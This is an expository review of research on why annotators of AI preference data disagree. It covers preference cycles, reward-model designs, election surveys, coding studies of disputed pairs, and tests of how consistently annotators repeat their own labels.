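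One direction is clear from the example, since scores that fall at every step around a loop can't return to where they started. For the other direction, if there is no cycle, some answer must beat all the others. Otherwise, we could keep moving from each answer to one that beats it, and because there are finitely many answers, we would eventually revisit one and complete a cycle. We can give the unbeaten answer the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

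Checking answers three at a time is enough to detect cycles, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either result between A and C gives a cycle of three. If C beats A, the cycle is A, B and C. If A beats C, the cycle is A, C and D.

Liu and colleagues then show that cycles become nearly certain as the number of answers grows. In their simplest case, at least three annotators each pick a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle among n answers is at least

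1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With five annotators the probability is 6.9 percent for three answers and 21.1 percent for four. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, and about eight of those would be cyclic on average.

Random ranking describes people poorly, so the result has been extended to the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer i has a weight λ_i. An annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on down the list. If all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, a bound of the same form holds, with constants that depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

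Every annotator in this model draws a ranking from the same distribution, so cycles can appear without opposing camps, and even when the population's preferences are not cyclic. The chance that a random annotator prefers answer i to answer j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the score. If the weights differ and enough people vote on a fixed set of answers, the majorities will follow the order of the weights, and a reward model can represent them perfectly. Cycles appear because the number of answers grows while the panel stays small. As more answers have weights between the same two limits, more of them are almost equally good, and a small panel's majority can favor either answer in a close pair. A cycle among many similar answers is therefore weak evidence of any conflict.

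The same work favors a training method called Nash learning from human feedback. Engineers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, without scoring each answer separately. They then train the assistant to write answers that a rival model can't beat more than half the time. Liu and colleagues proved that, without the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, the ideal assistant always gives the same answer if a majority prefers it to every other, and otherwise chooses at random among several. They present this random choice as a way to preserve minority preferences.

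In the meat example, the ideal mixture is A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. The assistant would condemn meat-eating in three conversations out of five, defend it in one, and set out the main positions in only one. This gives each camp something, but it is an odd way to treat a contested question. If there are two united camps of unequal size, the larger camp's favorite beats every other answer, so Nash learning would give that answer every time.

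### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Preferences can also be partly cyclic. Singh and Davidov split a set of comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. In the meat example, A leads B by one vote, B leads C by three and C leads A by one. If scores fully explained these leads, the leads would add up to zero around the loop. They add up to 5, so the cyclic part is a third of that, 5/3, in each comparison. Subtracting it leaves B ahead of A by 2/3 of a vote and A ahead of C by 2/3, the same order that the Bradley-Terry model gave.

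A cyclic part doesn't always create a cycle. In one of their examples, the ranking part puts A ahead of B by one point, B ahead of C by one and A ahead of C by two. The cyclic part adds one point each to A over B, B over C and C over A, which still leaves A ahead of C by one point. The preferences would become circular only if the cyclic part added more than two points to each.

The method suits comparisons that record how strongly people prefer one answer, the case Singh and Davidov mainly study. It can mislead on plain votes, because vote counts can have a cyclic part even when all the annotators agree. If all five annotators rank the answers A, B, C, then A leads B by five, B leads C by five and C trails A by five. The total around the loop is again 5, so the cyclic part is the same size as in the example with three camps. Votes record which answer each annotator preferred but not by how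 much, so A's lead over C can't be larger than its lead over B.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built the same division into a reward model. Their model gives each answer an ordinary score r and a vector v, and compares two answers with

s = r(A) − r(B) + v_A · W v_B

The matrix W reverses the sign of the last term when the answers swap places. The Bradley-Terry curve then turns s into the chance that people prefer A. The scores rank the answers, and the last term can represent cycles like rock, paper, scissors.

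On a standard benchmark, this model scored 57.63 percent when built on a small language model, against 56.40 percent for the best alternative. With a larger language model, the scores were 70.95 and 70.10 percent. It also learned cycles in a direct test, which shows that a model can learn cyclic preferences when they exist. The test doesn't show how often annotators have such preferences, because Huang and colleagues constructed the cycles from ratings on several qualities. The benchmark gains don't show this either, since much of the benchmark consists of factual and mathematical questions. The part of the model meant for cycles may also have picked up some ordinary ranking information, because its vectors didn't average to zero as the theory requires.

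### Five designers and four images

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to use cycles as a test for camps in *TASTE*, a study of graphic design. They recruited ten professional designers and divided them into two cohorts of five. For each prompt, four image generators each produced a design, and the designers compared all six pairs without knowing which generator had made which image. One cohort judged style on five criteria, and the other used four criteria to judge how well the images followed a description. Each criterion had its own set of 80 prompts.

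Designers often disagreed with one another, but the released data contain no cycles within any one designer's choices across 3,600 sets of comparisons. The procedure may have contributed to this consistency, since designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled.

Zhu and colleagues summarized agreement with three statistics. The first, *Kendall's tau*, is the number of image pairs that two designers ranked in the same order minus the number they ranked in opposite orders, divided by six, the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues averaged tau over the ten pairs of designers for each prompt. The second statistic is the majority's share of the five votes on each pair of images, and the third is the proportion of prompts with a majority cycle. For comparison, they drew groups of five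 people and four items from existing data on sushi, films and photo-style images.

| What people ranked | Median tau per prompt | Mean tau | Mean majority share | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: overall preference | 0.133 | 0.159 | 0.744 | 0.150 |
| Style: mood and tone | 0.133 | 0.147 | 0.737 | 0.125 |
| Style: visual hierarchy | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.734 | 0.087 |
| Style: color harmony | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0.723 | 0.138 |
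| Style: typography | 0.133 | 0.119 | 0.733 | 0.075 |
| Description: overall preference | 0.133 | 0.163 | 0.745 | 0.150 |
| Description: color accuracy | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.741 | 0.113 |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| Description: typography | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.767 | 0.062 |
| Sushi | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.739 | 0.107 |
| Films | 0.200 | 0.216 | 0.764 | 0.146 |
| Photo-style images | 0.267 | 0.302 | 0.790 | 0.060 |
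| Random rankings | 0 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.211 |

(Zhu and colleagues list 0.625 as the random majority share, but that is the probability of a 3 to 2 split. The average share under random ranking is 0.688.)

The designers agreed slightly more than chance would predict. Across all criteria, 17.3 percent of comparisons were unanimous, 36.1 percent split 4 to 1 and 46.6 percent split 3 to 2. Random rankings would give about 6, 31 and 63 percent.

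The cycle rates don't separate questions with checkable answers from questions of taste. A designer can check spatial accuracy against the prompt, yet judgments of spatial accuracy had a cycle rate of 0.150, the same as overall preference in the style cohort. Sushi rankings, which are purely a matter of taste, had a lower rate of 0.107. With 80 prompts, a rate of 0.150 means 12 cycles, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.09 to 0.24.

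Agreement didn't reliably identify checkable questions either. The designers also marked whether each image contained elements the prompt hadn't asked for. Krippendorff's alpha for those marks was 0.141 in the style cohort and 0.165 in the description cohort, slightly below the roughly 0.19 for the same designers' preference rankings. They mostly disagreed over whether a deviation was minor or absent. One designer marked 3 percent of images as having major deviations and another marked 26 percent, which suggests they applied different thresholds.

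### Do low cycle rates rule out camps?

Zhu and colleagues reasoned that camps with unrelated but internally consistent tastes would push the cycle rate above the random rate of 0.211, while a weak shared ranking with individual noise would push it below. The observed rate was below 0.211 on all nine criteria, and the difference was statistically significant on four. They concluded that the results rule out camps on every criterion and recommend training one model on everyone's votes, arguing that a model with a separate part for each camp would have no camps to fit.

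The two-camp proof undermines that conclusion. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share another, the cycle rate is zero. Two camps would therefore produce low cycle rates, which would rise toward 0.211 as individual noise outweighed the shared rankings. High rates would point to particular arrangements of three or more camps, such as the one in the meat example.

The observed averages of tau are positive, running from 0.103 to 0.224, which excludes total opposition between two camps as the usual pattern. If three designers held one ranking and two held its exact reverse, four of the ten pairs of designers would have a tau of 1 and six would have a tau of −1, for an average of −0.2. Partial opposition is still possible, because two united camps of three and two whose rankings have a tau of −0.4 with each other would average 0.16, close to the overall mean of 0.152. But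 two such camps could never split 4 to 1, and more than a third of the comparisons did, so the designers' rankings must have varied in some other way too. Camps whose members agree only loosely would also fit, since an average tau of 0.38 within camps and 0 between them gives the same overall mean of 0.152.

Which designers disagreed is better evidence. In the style cohort, the same designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria, and in the description cohort, one designer was in that pair on three of the four. This looks more like one outlier in each cohort than two opposing blocs. Each outlier could be careless or have unusual but consistent taste, and we can't tell which from the cycle rates or the average tau.

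### National elections

Elections are a larger test, and they certainly involve values. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined surveys from 253 elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) in 59 countries. More than 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and, in each election, looked for an option that beat every other one by majority.

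The surveys showed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority comparisons, in all 212 parliamentary elections. The only presidential election without one was Peru's in 2011, where the majority preferences formed a cycle. Resampling the respondents in each survey 10,000 times tested how easily the result could change. The cycle disappeared in 73.9 percent of the Peruvian samples. When respondents were weighted to correct for underrepresented groups, none of the 10,000 samples contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo beat every other candidate in 96.7 percent of them.

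Cycles appeared lower in the rankings in only four cases, among options that all lost to the same winner. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that the paradox has almost no practical importance in national elections.

This is probably because voters tend to judge parties along a few main lines of conflict, and sometimes only one. Suppose that everyone places three parties on a line from left to right and prefers parties closer to their own position. Then nobody ranks the middle party last, so anyone who prefers the left party to the middle one also prefers it to the right one. If the left party beats the middle one, it therefore beats the right one too. The same is true with left and right swapped, so a cycle can't form. In the meat example, the fifth annotator made a cycle possible by ranking the middle answer last.

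Close votes don't change this. In their *Electronic supplementary material to ’On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox’* (2025), Barbaro and Kurella examine three parties in the 2017 Dutch election: the conservative-liberal VVD, the Greens and the centrist D66. The head-to-head margins between them were only 8, 15 and 35 respondents. D66 still beat both others, since only 125 respondents ranked it last, compared with 268 for the VVD and 250 for the Greens.

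Voters choose among a handful of parties with known positions, while an assistant's answers to one prompt can differ in tone, length, accuracy and politics at once. Three answers about immigration could therefore produce more cycles than three parties do. But the surveys show that a country's voters can be narrowly divided over values without producing a cycle.

### How data pipelines treat cycles

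Most developers who encounter cycles treat them as faults. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had AI judges compare ten answers to each question and drew the results as arrows from winners to losers. They assumed that the answers have one true ordering and that each judge reverses some arrows by mistake. Their method adds up several judges' arrows, then removes the weakest ones needed to break every cycle. They proved that this recovers the true ordering with high probability if there are enough judges and each reverses an arrow less than half the time.

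The assumption was reasonable for much of their material. GPT-4o produced cycles on 64 percent of questions from a programming test and 38 percent from a mathematics test, where correctness doesn't depend on anyone's values. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so there were many chances for a cycle, and several of the answers may have been equally good. Across five benchmarks, removing cycles raised the average score of the judges' selected answers from 54.87 to 56.05. In the meat example, the same method would remove one of the two 3 to 2 majorities and return a consistent ranking, with no sign that the annotators had disagreed.

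Other pipelines can break up cycles without testing for them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Its large automated stage keeps a pair unchanged if the best reward model is confident enough in the recorded winner, and AI models judge the others again. A reward model's scores can't match every preference in a cycle, so at least one pair from each cycle will fail the check. A minority's preference will also fail wherever the reward model has learned the majority's, even without a cycle. For an earlier stage, AI models label each pair by how objective and how controversial it is, and human annotators follow different guidelines depending on the labels. These labels are based on the prompt and answers, so they can identify a two-sided conflict even when the votes contain no cycle.

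AI judges also produce cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three models on questions that call for long explanations, excluding requests for opinions and personal advice. Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority verdict counted. The test for cycles covers only cases where the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The third verdict then decides whether there is a cycle, so guessing would produce a cycle 50 percent of the time. In these cases, GPT-4o's verdicts were circular 4.7 percent of the time, Llama-4's 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's 15.3 percent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5 agreed with human preferences about two percentage points less often, while GPT-4o barely changed. Sensitivity to order may explain some of the cycles. Each rate describes a single model,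 so none of these cycles can come from disagreement between camps of judges. A project that replaces annotators with AI judges would need to measure how often each judge produces cycles on its own before treating a cycle in the majority verdicts across judges as a sign of disagreement.

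## What annotators disagree about when their disagreements are read

Splits and cycles don't show why people voted as they did, so some researchers have tried to find out by reading the disputed items and assigning each disagreement a cause. Social scientists call this coding, and the people who do it coders.

The main study of this kind on AI assistants is *Diverging Preferences*, in which Michael Zhang and colleagues examined two sets of preference pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four judgments from a pool of 189 annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each with three to five judgments from a pool of roughly 1,000. Those 12,000 include pairs that Nvidia left out of its public release because annotators disagreed too much. Most prompts in both sets come from real conversations with AI models.

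Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, more pairs diverge in MultiPref (39 percent) than in HelpSteer2 (24 percent), but fewer have strong preferences on both sides (11 percent versus 15 percent).

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories.

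| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself as a server and the other starts acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Style: verbosity | On whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer has 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | Two comparisons of regional hot pots, one as a numbered list and one under headings | 20% | 32% |
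| Style: aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | On acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejects the idea and the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one answer says it can't be evaluated and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
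| Refusal: comply or refuse | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one answer declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two ways of refusing | Asked why Latinos are privileged, both answers challenge the premise, one more bluntly | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Asked for an algorithm from number theory, one answer offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which does a different job | 14% | 24% |

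Each column adds up to about 160 percent because one pair can have several causes. For example, the long answer about necklaces might also have more headings.

The percentages are rough. After drawing up the list, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. The percentages appear to come from these samples, since all but one are even numbers, as they would be in a sample of 50. With a sample that small, a reported 38 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 52 percent. The coders also disagreed among themselves. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

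### What the causes mean for a flag

A developer who flagged every diverging pair in HelpSteer2 as value-laden would be correct in about 4 percent of cases, if we count disputes about safety or refusing a request as value disputes. The other flags would mostly mark differences of style, unclear requests and faulty answers.

The same rule would do better on MultiPref, where between 20 and 41 percent of diverging pairs involve safety, whether to comply or refuse, or how to refuse. This is a range because the three categories add up to 41 percent but overlap. The difference probably comes from the prompts, some of which are from an Anthropic dataset designed to draw harmful answers out of a model.

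Most of these disputes are about how an assistant should behave. None of the ten categories covers opposing moral or political views on the subject of the prompt, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Coders could have put such pairs in another category, but if they had been common among the 200 disputed pairs used to draw up the categories, they would probably have had their own.

They are probably absent partly because annotators can only disagree about differences between the two answers they see. Two assistants asked about eating meat may both set out the main positions, one in 100 words and the other in 400. Annotators with opposite views on meat would be voting on length. A flag might catch this prompt, but only by accident, and would miss it if everyone preferred the shorter answer.

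Strong opposition between annotators may be a better sign of a contested question than low agreement. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts the spread of ratings to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of about 1,000 real requests, and then read them. In 21 of the 50, some answers complied with the request and others refused. Another eight prompts were underspecified. Refusals were far more common among these prompts than among ordinary diverging pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset the researchers had also used to train and test such models. The ranking used predicted ratings, so actual ratings might not pick out the same prompts.

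### Preference or error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect "individual predilections" rather than annotator error. They report that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75 percent of disagreements. This is good evidence that few disagreements concern values, but much weaker evidence that few are errors.

The taxonomy has no category for annotators' mistakes. Its "errors" are mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts. If an inattentive annotator clicked at random on the necklace pair, a coder who saw 356 words on one side and 53 on the other would reasonably attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Most pairs differ somewhat in length or format, so a coder can nearly always find a stylistic explanation. Coding a sample of pairs on which annotators agreed would have shown how often those pairs differ in the same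 ways, but the coders read only disputed ones. A comparison in *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of disagreement among legal annotators, shows that earlier taxonomies did allow for annotator error.

Some of the pairs with faulty answers probably do involve annotation errors. A person who preferred the answer about the Sieve of Eratosthenes may have missed the mistake. Others may have noticed a mistake and thought it minor, and the coders couldn't tell these cases apart. Underspecified prompts don't fit the conclusion well either, since two people who read a request differently may have the same tastes.

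Whether a preference about length is legitimate also depends on the instructions. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, though annotators should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that tie on everything else. An annotator who picks a less accurate answer because it is shorter has made an error under those rules, but has only expressed a taste in a project without them.

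Annotators' written reasons give a different impression from the coders' list. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify these reasons and found that they mentioned helpfulness and correctness most often, followed by coherence and length. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues searched the reasons for keywords and found words related to correctness in about 49 percent and words related to length, including "detailed" and "thorough", in 31 percent. These reasons make it risky to assume that a visible difference in length decided the vote. They don't refute the coders, though, because they also cover pairs on which annotators agreed, and the guidelines told annotators which qualities to consider.

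Annotators' preferences are not always settled, either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator in PRISM, a large international dataset, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

People can also disagree in a forced choice when they would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark three answers to each of 107 value-laden prompts as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt, and on 79 percent of prompts a majority accepted more than one answer. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer. The result therefore doesn't require Chua and colleagues' explanation that there are several valid cultural perspectives. The study does show that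 people are often content with several answers to a sensitive question, so a 3 to 2 vote between two of them may not reflect any conflict.

None of this makes low agreement a reliable sign of contested values. If a disagreement coded as a matter of style was really caused by a careless vote, flagging that pair as contested would still be a false alarm.

### Offensive tweets

Earlier coding studies of other material reached very different results. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (*Why Don't You Do It Right?*, 2023) studied tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter that five crowd workers had labeled as offensive or not. A linguist coded the cause of disagreement in 2,574 tweets without a unanimous label. A second linguist coded 200 of them, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.59.

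| Main cause | 3 to 2 votes | 4 to 1 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 (66%) | 703 (67%) |
| Ambiguity | 302 (20%) | 201 (19%) |
| Missing information | 218 (14%) | 142 (13%) |
| Careless labeling | 2 (0.1%) | 10 (0.9%) |

Subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement in two-thirds of these tweets, so low agreement looks like a much better sign of differing perspectives here than in assistant data. Subjectivity was the main cause about as often in 3 to 2 votes as in 4 to 1 votes, and flagging only the 3 to 2 votes would miss 703 subjective disagreements.

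The high figure for subjectivity is less reliable than it looks. Sandri and colleagues break down part of the data further, and about 60 percent of the subjective cases in that part belong to a subtype called "personal bias". The coders knew nothing about the workers' beliefs, so they inferred bias when a tweet dealt with a divisive topic. Sandri and colleagues suggest, for instance, that workers who found attacks on Donald Trump inoffensive were probably Biden supporters. Xu and Jurgens point out that this treats the annotator's identity as a property of the text. The result is also partly circular, because the coders took a divisive topic as evidence that values caused the disagreement. Most other subjective cases involve swear words, which some people find hurtful and others read as emphasis. For about 40 percent of the tweets, the disagreement had more than one cause, and the table counts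 only the one the coder thought most likely.

Very few labels were counted as careless because the team that built the dataset had already excluded unreliable workers, and the category covered only labels that were plainly wrong.

Annotators who classify their own disagreements admit to more mistakes. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of Reddit threads, three experts reviewed their answers to eight detailed questions about 47 English comments. Across all the questions, they attributed about a fifth of their disagreements to error alone, more than a third to the different answers all being correct, and a little under a third to differences in perspective. The sample is small, and the questions were more intricate than "offensive or not", which left more room for error. Still, an outside coder might have attributed many of these errors to differences in perspective.

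### Inferences from a sentence

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied a task that seems to have little to do with values. Annotators read one sentence and decide whether a second follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. In one case, a speaker says that a venue isn't large enough and that about forty thousand people squeezed in. Three of five annotators thought it followed that the venue "doesn't hold many people", and two saw a contradiction, because they disagreed about how many people count as "many".

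The two researchers sorted such disagreements into ten causes in three groups: uncertain meaning, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits. Among the 400 items they used to develop the scheme, the most common single causes were inferences that are likely but not certain (29 percent) and the meaning of a particular word (17 percent). On 110 further items, agreement between the two coders had an alpha of 0.69. None of the ten causes concerns values. A developer who flagged low-agreement items in this dataset would collect items with vague words and uncertain inferences, though the votes on them look much like those on the tweets.

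These items also show how unreliable a small panel can be. Jiang and de Marneffe worked mostly with 1,599 items on which exactly three of five annotators had agreed. Another team had since collected 100 new labels for each item. On 289 items, or 18 percent, more than 80 of the 100 new annotators chose the same label, so the original panel had split on items that most people find fairly clear.

High agreement doesn't prove that a text is clear. In 18 percent of 124 items whose interpretation depended on an uncertain word, at least 80 of 100 annotators chose the same label. Most of them had settled on one reading of a sentence that allowed several. In assistant data, a request with two possible meanings could similarly get a unanimous vote, and nobody would learn that the assistant should have asked which one the user meant.

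### Agreement by type of task

If disagreement separated questions of fact from questions of value or taste, annotators should agree more on code and science than on general requests. Wang and colleagues report agreement for each type of task in HelpSteer3-Preference, so these can be compared directly. They use the same gap-weighted kappa for each type as for the whole dataset, where it is 0.890.

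| Task | Pairs | Kappa | Standard deviation of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |

Agreement on the first three is nearly identical, although annotators mentioned correctness more often for science (62 percent of written reasons) and code (55 percent) than for general prompts (49 percent). But this similarity in agreement is uninformative, because the filtering kept only votes within two points of one another. Even if every remaining trio were as divided as the filter allows, with two identical votes and a third two points away, kappa would still be about 0.7, given the spread of preferences in this dataset.

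Wang and colleagues explain that a larger gap suggests a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. A flag would have to tell these two causes apart. The project also excluded unsafe prompts and requests for medical, legal or financial advice, which removed many of the prompts most likely to divide people over values. A fairer test would compare task types by the share of pairs the filter removed, or by the agreement among all the original votes.

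The lower kappa for multilingual prompts is also misleading. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, who more often called one answer only slightly better, so more of their votes sat near the middle of the scale. When votes cluster there, chance alone produces less disagreement, which lowers kappa even if annotators disagree no more than before. If the standard deviations in the table are a rough guide to the spread of individual votes, the average squared gap between two annotators is about 0.83 for multilingual prompts and 0.87 for general ones, so by this measure the multilingual annotators disagreed no more than the others.

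## What happens when the same annotator is asked again

An annotator who clicked the wrong answer by accident will probably click the right one next time. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong should still say so next week, even if the question is worded differently. A second round of votes can therefore help separate disagreements caused by mistakes from those caused by different beliefs, which can look identical in the first round.

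In an earlier example, 10 percent of prompts were contested, annotators were right on 80 percent of the factual ones, and a prompt with a 3 to 2 vote had a 21 percent chance of being contested. Suppose the same five people forget their first answers and vote again, and anyone with a firm view repeats it 90 percent of the time.

| Why the annotators split 3 to 2 | Chance that all five repeat their votes |
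|---|---|
| Firm, opposing values | 59% |
| Independent slips on a factual question | 2% |
| Everyone guessed | 3% |
| Firm beliefs about a fact, some of them false | 59% |

If errors on factual prompts are independent slips and all five people repeat their votes, the chance that the prompt is contested rises from 21 to 90 percent. Ten votes from five people are then more informative than single votes from 25 people, which gave 83 percent. Repetition also removes most of the questions on which everyone guesses. Single votes can't distinguish these from evenly contested questions, however many people vote. The extra work is moderate because only 29 percent of prompts in the example split 3 to 2 and need a second round.

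This strict rule, though, misses 41 percent of the contested prompts that split 3 to 2. Allowing one annotator to change sides would catch 92 percent of those prompts, but only 59 percent of flagged prompts would then be contested. Repetition doesn't help if annotators' errors are firm false beliefs instead of slips, because people repeat those beliefs as reliably as they repeat their values. In that case, the chance that a flagged prompt is contested stays at 21 percent.

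### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on some political issues, people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

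The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. These *constructed preferences* depend on how the question is asked. People may choose A over B but score B higher, or respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to RLHF. In their view, a non-attitude contains no information about an annotator's values, while a constructed preference contains a little, because it shows which considerations the annotator finds relevant.

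### How often annotators agree with themselves

Few projects check whether annotators give the same answer when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave the interval between repeats showed items again within a single session, when annotators may remember their answers. Two of the papers compared intervals, and both found that annotators were less consistent after longer ones.

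Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 16 crowd workers labeled 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four datasets, 50 from each, and all had high disagreement among the original annotators.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier label | Items with low agreement between people but high self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 18% |
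| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 10% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 10% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 14.5% |

Two different people gave the same item different labels 33 percent of the time, and the same person asked twice did so 26 percent of the time. Stable differences between people therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement on these items. Self-agreement ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 percent across people, so a few careless workers weren't to blame. Someone who independently answers a yes-or-no question wrongly by accident 15 percent of the time would agree with themselves about 74.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the figure for offensive language.

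Abercrombie and colleagues had proposed sorting items by both kinds of agreement. If people disagree with one another but are individually consistent, the item is probably subjective. If they are also individually inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. This method is close to the flag in the opening example, but the experiment failed to validate it. Two postdoctoral researchers labeled the items subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels had no significant relationship to either kind of agreement. The test was weak because the two researchers barely agreed on the labels (their kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks) and had to settle their differences by discussion. The last column of the table is also discouraging, because the pattern that should indicate differing perspectives was slightly more common for inferences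 between sentences than for offensive language, even though values matter much more in judging offensive language.

An annotator's consistency may depend more on how far rules settle the answer than on whether values are involved. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator working on the grammar of medieval Latin documents met the same phrases again weeks or months later and made the same decisions more than 99 percent of the time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labeled the function of each, then did it again five weeks to ten months later. Although the expert had invented the labels, their kappa with their own earlier labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The comparison is limited because each study had only one annotator and the Latin phrases were formulaic and easy to repeat. Still, the expert kept changing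 the labels on the myths without being careless or disagreeing with anyone about values.

### Reviewing a label and its reason

A second vote shows whether a person changed their answer, but not whether either answer was a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) addressed this by asking annotators to explain their labels and later judge the explanations.

"VariErr NLI: Separating Annotation Error from Human Label Variation" reports new labels for 500 sentence pairs, taken from the disputed inference items that another team had labeled 100 times each. The four annotators were the paper's first author and three master's students in computational linguistics. They could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

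At least a month later, the same four annotators saw every label and reason for each item, including their own, with names removed. They made 7,732 judgments about whether a reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it endorsed their own reason in this second round. If two or more labels on an item remain after errors are removed, the item has genuine variation.

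In one item, the text says that newspaper inserts might be priced "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and annotators judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the text gives only the low end of the price range, and all four later endorsed both reasons. A third had said that it follows, but all four rejected that annotator's reason on review. The fourth had called it a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not $5. That annotator withdrew the label on review, although two of the others thought the reason made sense. The rule counts the label as an error because its author rejected it, but a rule based on the other annotators' judgments would have kept it.

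Before review, the 500 items had 878 different labels, counting each label once per item however many people chose it. Review found that 129 of these (15 percent) were errors, leaving 749. The number of labels beyond one per item fell from 378 to 249, so by this measure about a third of the disagreement was error. At least a quarter of the items kept two or more valid labels. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when only labels endorsed by the annotators who gave them counted, and to 0.69 when a majority of the other annotators had to endorse them instead.

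(Weber-Genzel and colleagues also say that 188 items were "self-identified as errors". Since 129 faulty labels can't affect more than 129 items, the larger number probably counts items with at least one reason that its author failed to endorse, even if another reason saved the label.)

This is much better evidence about error than an outside coder's guess, because annotators recorded their reasons as they worked and later judged those reasons themselves. But annotators saw one another's reasons during the review, so some may have withdrawn a defensible label because the others disagreed. An annotator with a firm misconception would also endorse it both times. Chew and colleagues later used both rounds to fit a statistical model that separates lasting differences between annotators from other sources of variation.

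### Can software find the errors?

Reviewing every label for these 500 items takes about 15 hours per annotator, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. *Average precision* scores a ranking, and it is 100 percent when every error comes before every valid label.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
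|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Small language model, watched during training | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5, judging the reasons | 17.6% | 21 |
| GPT-4, judging the reasons | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes among 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
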